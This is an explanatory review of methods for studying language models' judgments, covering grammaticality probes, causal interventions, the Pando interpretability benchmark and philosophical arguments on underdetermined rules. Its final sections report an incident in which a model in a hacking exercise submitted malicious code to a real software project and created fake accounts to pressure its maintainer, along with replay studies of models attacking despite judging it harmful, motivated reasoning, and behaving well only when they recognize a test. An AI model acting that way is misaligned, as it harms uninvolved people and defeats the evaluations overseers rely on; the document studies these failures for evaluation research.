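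Li and Kim used a simpler classifier with almost nothing to tune. They averaged the activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences separately and used the difference between the two averages as the direction. Their training sentences came from Adger's textbook and *Linguistic Inquiry*, the same sources whose reliability Sprouse and colleagues had tested. They studied 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters and counted a classifier as successful on a BLiMP paradigm if it clearly beat classifiers trained on shuffled labels. The classifiers succeeded on 13% of the paradigms in the smallest model and 94% in the largest.

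On minimal pairs, this classifier was up to 13 points worse than string probability in small models and up to 7 points better in larger ones. Wang and colleagues' classifiers may have done better partly because they had adjustable weights and used the best layer, usually one in the middle, whereas Li and Kim always used the last layer.

Li and Kim's main contribution is their controls. In "These dogs likes to jump", the error appears at "likes". Classifiers trained on the activations just before such errors could not detect them. Li and Kim also trained classifiers on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A classifier that had merely learned to recognize probable sentences should have failed, but average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. Removing the part of the direction the classifiers had learned that was shared with properties such as plausibility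 also made little difference, but removing the part shared with other grammatical contrasts reduced accuracy to about chance.

Their English classifiers transferred well to other languages in two Llama models but much less well in one OLMo and one Qwen model. A model can therefore represent grammaticality in a way that works across languages, but this method does not find such a representation in every model.

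### Represented but not used

In He and colleagues' study, classifiers applied to models' internal representations scored 97% on syntax, while the models themselves scored 56.1% when prompted. But a classifier can find information that the model never uses, so He and colleagues go too far when they suggest treating its score as a reliable measure of the model's competence. For example, a model might represent whether a request names a real person but ignore this when deciding whether to refuse.

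*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compares the features that match a classifier for true statements with the features that affect a model's answers. The researchers instructed a Gemma model to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly, then broke its activations down into thousands of smaller features. They ranked the features by how closely they matched the classifier's direction and, separately, by how strongly they affected the model's answer. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features that ranked high only for the classifier and 1% for random ones. The gap was smaller when the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half (12.2% against 8.5%).

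The gap between what a classifier can recover from a model and what controls the model's behavior depends on the model and the property. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that a classifier could often recover a word's broader category from Qwen3 14B, but that the same directions only weakly controlled the model's predictions. By contrast, *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the representation of a preference for "men and women" over "women and men" did change the model's preference.

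A classifier's direction may also depend on how the researcher worded the prompts. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied directions meant to show whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. He kept the tasks identical and changed only the text that presented them as a test or as ordinary use, in 36 combinations. Two halves of the tasks gave almost identical directions when the wording was the same (a cosine similarity of 0.9995), but the similarity between directions from different wordings averaged only 0.37. The choice of wording also determined whether larger Qwen models seemed more or less aware of being tested. Noël didn't study grammar or test whether the models used these directions, but his result is a good reason to train a classifier on several wordings before naming what it detects.

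A direction can also depend on the form of the answer. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) describes a direction for judging whether an answer is correct, trained on "yes" and "no" replies. Pushing the activations along it moved the model's verdict by 2.39 units when the labels were "yes" and "no", but by 1.30 or 0.46 when they were letters, depending on which letter meant "correct". The average for the letter labels was 0.88, just over a third of the original effect. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* describes a similar problem with ratings. Just before a model answers, the direction for almost any rated property partly encodes the number the model is about to give, so pushing along that direction raises the rating whatever the property means.

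### Swapping part of a sentence's representation

To show that a model uses a representation, a researcher has to change it and see what happens. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, did this for sentences in which a phrase has moved away from its usual place. Linguists call the moved phrase a filler and the place it left a gap:

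- I know who the man liked.
- I know that the man liked him.

In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the filler and the gap comes after "liked". A model that has learned the pattern should predict a full stop after "liked" in that sentence, but a word like "him" after "I know that the man liked".

The researchers ran both beginnings through Pythia models and copied one component of the activations from the "who" sentence into the "that" sentence, at the same layer and the same position. If $s$ stands for the activations in the "who" sentence, $b$ for those in the "that" sentence and $a$ for a direction of length 1, the new activations are

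$$b' = b + (s \cdot a - b \cdot a)\,a$$

Suppose there were only two numbers, with $s = (5, 2)$, $b = (1, 7)$ and $a = (1, 0)$. The result would be $(5, 7)$, with the first number taken from the "who" sentence and the second unchanged from the "that" sentence. A program searched for the direction that best made the model continue the "that" sentence as if it contained "who". After a successful swap, a full stop became more likely relative to "him", although the model had read the same words.

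Finding a direction with this effect proves little, because the program had searched for one. Better evidence comes from the study's seven constructions, which included sentences like "It was the boy that the man liked". Directions trained on six of them also changed predictions in the seventh, and had a larger effect there than in two control tasks. One control was subject–verb agreement. In the other, the model also had to choose between a full stop and "him", but the choice depended on the verb ("ran" or "liked") instead of a filler. The smaller effect on this task shows that the direction didn't just make full stops more or less likely.

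But the models' mechanism didn't quite match the linguists' rule. Swaps worked better when both fillers were people or both were things, although this shouldn't affect the grammar. Directions learned from one-clause sentences also transferred poorly to two-clause sentences, especially around the first verb. Boguraev and colleagues point out that people's behavior has exceptions too, so it is unclear how regular a mechanism must be to count as a rule.

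In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) repeated the swap on a small model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by age 12. They found signs of a shared mechanism, but it varied with the particular words, and the model needed far more text than children do.

These swaps change next-word predictions, from which string probabilities are calculated. They don't show what produces a model's answer when someone asks whether a sentence is grammatical, and Song and colleagues found that such answers often disagree with judgments based on string probabilities. For grammaticality in general, Li and Kim found a boundary inside the model but left to future work its causal link to how the model processes sentence structure.

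### Pando

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, used planted rules to test whether looking inside a model is worth the effort when trying to predict its judgments. They trained 720 copies of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to give yes-or-no answers about cars, movies or possible policy violations. Each case had ten fields, which for a car included brand, color, price and horsepower.

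Each model learned a randomly generated decision tree that used one to four of the fields. With a two-field tree, the answer might be yes for new cars with more than 350 horsepower and for used cars with less. The researchers kept only models whose answers matched their tree in more than 95% of new cases. They trained a third of the models to give the true reason for each answer, a third to give a false reason based on unrelated fields, and a third to give no reason.

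GPT-5.1 acted as the investigator. It saw ten random cases with the model's answers, sometimes with the output of one tool, and wrote a rule. GPT-4.1 then used this rule to predict the model's answers in 90 more cases. The table shows the percentage it predicted correctly. The margin of error is about two percentage points for most figures.

| What the investigator had besides the ten answers | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
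|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients: how much a small change to each field's representation would affect the answer | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching: a refined way of tracing the answer back to the fields | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens: the words each layer points toward | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Similarity between activations and the input words | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
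| Sparse autoencoder: features with written descriptions | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing: a map of how features influence each other | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the models gave true reasons for their answers, reading those reasons helped the investigator more than any internal tool did. When the reasons were false, the investigator did slightly worse than with the answers alone. Among the internal tools, only gradients and relevance patching helped consistently, and relevance patching helped more. The other four made little difference or lowered accuracy slightly.

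Relevance patching helped most with rules of medium difficulty. Among models that gave no reasons, it raised accuracy from 83.9% to 90.4% for rules with two fields and from 64.5% to 70.9% for rules with three. One-field rules left little room for improvement because accuracy was already 94.4% from the answers alone. With four fields, accuracy reached only 60.8% even with relevance patching. It was still much better at identifying which fields mattered, but a four-field tree contains 15 tests, and ten answers aren't enough to determine all their thresholds. Relevance patching also helped more when there were fewer answers. With only three, it raised accuracy by about 10 points for models that gave false reasons or none.

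Zhong and colleagues also examined why most of the tools failed. In the car task, the logit lens scored some fields higher than others whether or not they were part of the rule. The field's identity explained 47% of the variation in these scores, and whether the field was part of the rule added only 2%, so the logit lens mostly showed what the model was processing. For relevance patching, which showed what affected the model's answer, whether the field was part of the rule added 56%.

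A program given only the ten answers and the fact that the rule was a decision tree did about as well as GPT-5.1 with gradients, without looking inside the model. It predicted each new case by a vote among trees that fit the answers, and scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three groups. This makes the tools' advantage look smaller, since knowing the rule's form can help as much as a working internal tool. However, an investigator of a real model wouldn't know the form.

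Real models are also harder to study because their inputs don't come divided into ten labeled fields. But the investigator in *Pando* had to work with random cases, while a researcher using judgment probes can choose cases on which the remaining rules disagree. That might make ten answers far more informative, though Zhong and colleagues leave that test for later work.

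## What judgments cannot settle

Judgments about cases can separate two rules only if the rules disagree about some case. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), the philosopher W. V. Quine asked what happens when two rules agree on every case.

### Two grammars for the same sentences

Quine imagines two schools in Denmark that teach boys English. One uses an old-fashioned grammar modeled on Latin, the other a streamlined modern grammar, and the two grammars allow exactly the same sentences. The boys all end up speaking alike. Both grammars fit everything they say, but each guides only the boys who learned it. What native English speakers say also fits both grammars, but Quine thinks neither guides them, since for him a rule guides only people who know it and can state it.

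Chomsky holds that one system of rules guides native speakers, although they can't state it. Quine objects that if two grammars allow the same sentences, speakers' judgments about which sentences are good can't show which grammar guides them. A description can be true of behavior without playing any part in producing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives the example of a cyclist rounding a corner, whose movements fit a set of physical equations that the cyclist need not know.

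Ludlow (2011), in *The Philosophy of Generative Linguistics*, illustrates the problem with two tiny grammars of English. They divide a sentence like "Smith sees every dog" differently:

- [Smith] [sees every dog]
- [Smith sees] [every dog]

Both grammars produce exactly the same 220 sentences, so judgments about whether a string of these words is a good sentence can't favor either one. Asking speakers which division is correct wouldn't help. Quine points out that the linguist is looking for a test of what "correct division" means, and can't get one by asking someone else the same unclear question.

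Chomsky's reply, as Ludlow reports it, is that this is ordinary in science, where several theories always fit the evidence collected so far. Linguists then look for other evidence, including different kinds of judgments. "Flying planes can be dangerous" has two meanings, one about the activity of flying planes and one about planes in flight. A grammar that assigns the sentence two structures can explain this, but a bare list of good sentences can't. Longer sentences help too. In "Smith sees every dog and Jones does too", "does" stands in for "sees every dog", which suggests that those words form a unit. English has no word that stands in for "Smith sees".

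A linguist could repair the second grammar by adding special rules for "does". The two grammars would then agree again on every sentence, so the choice between them would depend on which is simpler and on evidence other than judgments. Chomsky (2007), in *Symposium on Margaret Boden, Mind as Machine*, says such evidence might come from "acquisition, aphasia, neuroscience, biochemistry, in fact any source".

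Quine and Chomsky disagreed less than this exchange suggests. Quine allowed that speakers might have one grammar implicitly in mind, and suggested looking at which transformations and inferences they accept. He complained that nobody had said clearly what would count as evidence. According to Ludlow, he later gave up the argument as it applied to grammars.

### One hundred axioms or twenty-one

The philosopher Gareth Evans gave a more explicit answer in 1981. *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) describes Evans's example, a language with only ten names and ten predicates. Every sentence joins a name to a predicate, as in "John is bald", so the language has 100 sentences.

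Ten names and ten predicates can form 100 simple sentences. A theorist could describe what these sentences mean with 100 axioms, one per sentence. Another theorist could use 21: ten for whom each name refers to, ten for what each predicate is true of, and one for how to combine them. Both theories give every sentence the same meaning, so asking what the sentences mean can't distinguish the two theories.

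Evans proposed looking at the causes of a speaker's understanding. If the 100-axiom theory describes a speaker, that speaker has 100 separate internal states. If the shorter theory does, the speaker has 20 states, one for each word, and each helps explain the speaker's reaction to ten sentences. These possibilities lead to different patterns when people learn or lose the language. The same reasoning gives two tests for a model.

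| Test | One state per sentence | One state per word |
|---|---|---|
| A person who knows the predicates learns a new name from one sentence | Understands only that sentence | Also understands the name with the other nine predicates |
| A person with a brain injury no longer understands "John is bald" | The other 99 sentences survive | Other sentences about John, or about baldness, tend to go too |
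| A researcher trains a model to treat "John is bald" as being about Harry | Only that sentence changes | Other sentences with "John" change too |
| A researcher disables the parts of a model that matter most for "John is bald" | Only that sentence fails | Other sentences with "John" or "bald" fail too |

The tests on a model need a control, because further training can also change unrelated behavior, and disabling part of the model can impair it generally. The researcher should check that the results for sentences like "Harry is happy", which share neither word, change much less.

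These tests also work for judgments other than grammatical ones. Suppose a model refuses 100 kinds of request, which combine ten harmful purposes with ten ways of wording each. A researcher could train it to accept one kind and see which others it stops refusing. If it stops refusing the others with the same purpose, it probably has something like a rule about purposes. If nothing else changes, it may have learned the refusals one by one.

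Wright doubts that such findings would vindicate the 21 axioms. Someone could keep the list of 100 meanings and add that a single internal state is involved in every sentence containing "John". The amended list would explain the learning and the losses just as well, without claiming that the speaker has anything like an axiom about whom "John" refers to. Wright also points out that Evans has only 20 states for his 21 axioms, so nothing in the speaker corresponds to the axiom about combining words. These are good objections to the claim that a speaker contains a theory of meaning. They matter less for predicting what a model will do after further training, because the amended list and the 21 axioms lead to the same predictions.

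### Whether a judgment comes from the rule

Evans's tests assume that a speaker's reaction to a sentence comes from the states that produce ordinary speech and understanding. Michael Devitt questions this in *Linguistics is not Psychology*. He quotes Chomsky's view that unconscious knowledge of the rules leads to conscious judgments by "computations similar to straight deduction", which would make the speaker's competence the source of intuitions about sentences.

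Devitt thinks a speaker's judgment about a sentence is an opinion, whereas Schütze and Sprouse compare it to a percept like loudness or pain. In Devitt's account, competence lets the speaker understand the sentence or try saying it. The speaker then quickly forms an opinion of the result, using general intelligence and whatever ideas about language they have picked up. These opinions are usually right about simple cases, because every adult has long experience with the language. But a rule inferred from them could partly reflect how people think about sentences.

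Evidence from people who aren't judging sentences can reduce the doubt. If readers slow down at the word that makes a sentence bad, or if speakers avoid the construction in conversation, the question probably didn't produce the rule. For language models, Devitt's doubt already has some experimental support. Song and colleagues found that a model's answers about sentences gave no special information about that model's own string probabilities, which is a reason to check whether the answers and the probabilities lead to the same rule.

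### Inputs nobody has tested

Two rules can also agree on every input a researcher has tried and disagree on the next one. Saul Kripke gave a famous example in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Everything this person has done fits addition, but it also fits an operation that Kripke calls "quus":

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

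A person is asked for 68 + 57 and says 125. A skeptic objects that, by the rule the person used before, the answer should have been 5. Kripke asks what fact about the person makes the skeptic wrong.

Ludlow explains why Kripke thought that looking for the program the person is running wouldn't solve the problem, even if the person were a computer. A machine accepts only finitely many numbers, so indefinitely many programs match everything it will ever do. Its parts can also break, and we can call the result a malfunction only if we know what the machine was supposed to compute. People usually settle that by asking what its designer intended.

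For a language model, part of the puzzle is easy to solve, because a researcher can ask it for 68 + 57. But if the model answers 5, it may have made a mistake in addition or correctly followed another rule. Developers often can't settle which by saying what they intended, because they train a model without writing most of its rules themselves. The best available evidence is the pattern of wrong answers. If they become rarer when the model has more time to reason, or if the model corrects them when it checks its work, it is reasonable to call them mistakes. If the model answers 5 for every number from 57 up, the other rule describes it better.

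Kripke asked what it is to mean addition, which is a different question from how to predict the next answer. But researchers face the prediction problem with more ordinary rules than quus. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen studied models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. BERT, a Google model from 2018, did well on the standard test of this skill, but McCoy and colleagues suspected that it and other models relied on a shortcut, answering "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first.

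"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested whether models treat a sentence as implying any other sentence made from its words. It introduced a new test, HANS, in which this shortcut often fails. For instance, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but doesn't imply it. The models were nearly always right when the second sentence followed from the first and usually wrong when it didn't. They had scored well on the standard test because it contained few such cases.

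The result is a clear case of a high score that supported the wrong rule, though BERT is very old and the result is no evidence that current models use the same shortcut. The training data also contained few counterexamples to the shortcut, and the models did much better after McCoy and colleagues added some. So when the training data is open, a researcher can look for shortcuts that would have worked on it and write test inputs on which those shortcuts fail.

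### What more examples can guarantee

In 1967, E. Mark Gold studied mathematically whether enough examples must eventually lead a learner to the right rule. His learner receives an endless series of examples and names a rule after each one. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always names the right rule.

A language might allow any number of "very"s in phrases like "a very, very old house", or it might set a limit of one, two, three or any other number. No learner that hears only correct phrases can find the right rule in every case. If a learner would always find the limit when there was one, it could fail on the language without a limit. A speaker of that language could repeat the phrase with one "very" until the learner guessed a limit of one, then add the phrase with two until it guessed two, and continue this way forever, so that the learner never settled on the right answer.

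The learner can solve this problem if it also hears incorrect phrases and someone labels each phrase as correct or incorrect. It can guess that there is no limit until it hears an incorrect phrase, and from then on guess that the limit is the highest number of "very"s in any correct phrase so far. This works in every case, as long as every phrase eventually appears.

Gold proved that the same difference holds much more generally. With correct examples alone, no learner can learn every language in a collection that includes all finite languages and even one infinite language. With labeled examples, a learner can learn nearly every type of grammar that linguists have proposed. It picks the first grammar on a list of all the candidates that fits the labels so far. Each wrong grammar listed before the right one is eventually ruled out by an example.

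Judgments label examples as correct or incorrect, whereas a record of what a model writes is more like a collection of correct examples. This is a strong theoretical reason to use judgment probes instead of only reading a model's output. But Gold's result does not establish when the learner will be right. A learner who has heard that phrases with one to 50 "very"s are all correct will guess that there is no limit, but the limit may be 51. If there is no limit, the learner is right from the start, but no finite number of examples can prove it.

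We can set a date for finding the rule only if we already know something more about it. For example, if we know that any limit on the number of "very"s is at most ten, labels for the phrases with one to eleven "very"s show whether there is a limit and what it is. Choosing which inputs to label, as in query learning, can also save a lot of time. But Gold assumed that every label is correct and that the rule never changes, whereas real models answer inconsistently and companies update them.

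### Judging an attack and carrying it out

Even a perfect account of a model's judgments might not describe what the model does. Labov's Philadelphians used a form of "anymore" that they said they never used, and models can have a more serious gap between what they say and what they do. This gap is hard to study with questionnaires, which collect only answers. Freedman and Toni, for example, compared the attribute a model called most important with the options it picked, but both were answers to questions. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made it possible to compare a model's answers with what it did partway through a long task.

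In July 2026, UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most severe case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute says that no real-world harm resulted.

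In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the moment before the model submitted the code. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of earlier steps that a model works from in long tasks like this one. Each piece suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. They either let the model continue, with another program imitating the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. This is close to a minimal pair, because the model had the same information both times and only its task changed.

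With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section stating "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples. So an explicit prohibition usually stopped the model, but evidence that it was about to harm someone did not, even though it interpreted that evidence correctly when asked.

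Six of the seven models compared, from Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause real harm. The size of this gap between judgment and conduct depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models, all from Anthropic. The replays also began with an attack already under way and some of the models' usual safeguards switched off. They show that a model can act against its own judgment, but they do not measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

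This may be because the question itself brings up harm, which the model might not otherwise consider. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs in which it attacked included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Asking a model "Would this hurt anyone?" can therefore show how it judges harm without showing whether it thinks about harm while it works.

Another explanation is that the model reasons its way to the conclusion that suits the task. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reasoning in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Careless mistakes should sometimes have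 favored the opposite conclusion, so the pattern is good evidence of what the researchers call motivated reasoning.

A researcher could help separate these explanations by asking about harm partway through the task and then letting the model continue. If it stops attacking, it probably hadn't been considering the harm. If it admits the harm and attacks anyway, prompting it to think about harm won't be enough to stop it.

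Wright retells an argument from Evans about a rat that avoids a food that once made it sick. The rat's "belief" that the food is poisonous amounts to nothing more than this avoidance. A person who believes a food is poisonous can use that belief for any purpose, such as avoiding the food, keeping it away from the children, or serving it to an enemy. By this standard, Mythos 5's judgment that the attack was harmful was closer to the rat's aversion, since it shaped the answers to questions but not the attack.

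Only observing a model's behavior can show whether a judgment has this wider influence. Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking exercises and measured how often eight models attacked outsiders. A test like this should accompany judgment probes of any rule that is supposed to govern actions.

### When the model recognizes a test

Simulations raise a further problem, because the model may realize it is in one. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replays for this reason. They think such recognition may also partly explain why Opus 5.5, the newest Anthropic model they tested, did better than its predecessors. Opus 5.5 more often mentioned in its reasoning that someone might be evaluating its alignment, and models that suspected this generally didn't attack.

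Recognizing a simulation doesn't always make a model behave better. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by saying that the targets weren't real. A model may behave well because it suspects someone is grading its conduct, or use the belief that nobody can get hurt as an excuse to behave badly. A researcher who records only whether the model mentioned a test would mix up these two effects.

A model that is harmless only when it recognizes a test is a practical case of Kripke's problem. On every test it recognizes, it behaves the same as a model that is always harmless, so adding more recognizable tests can't tell the two apart. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its risk assessment that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes. A test can also miss bad conduct when the model doesn't recognize it. In an earlier case study, UK AISI warned that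 sophisticated models might attempt sabotage only when confident of success.

To reduce the uncertainty, a researcher can use a factorial design that crosses the request with cues that suggest a test, such as an obviously fictional company name, and measure whether the cues change the model's behavior. If the model's weights are available, the researcher can also alter its internal representation of being tested, as in the intervention studies described earlier. Records of ordinary use also help because they involve no test to recognize, but they seldom contain the rare situations that matter most.

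Bad conduct in a test still counts as evidence if the model says the situation is simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it that way, partly because some models say the same thing in real use, as Mythos 5 did about a real person. Good conduct in a test that the model recognized is weaker evidence, because a model that behaves well only when someone is checking would also have behaved well.
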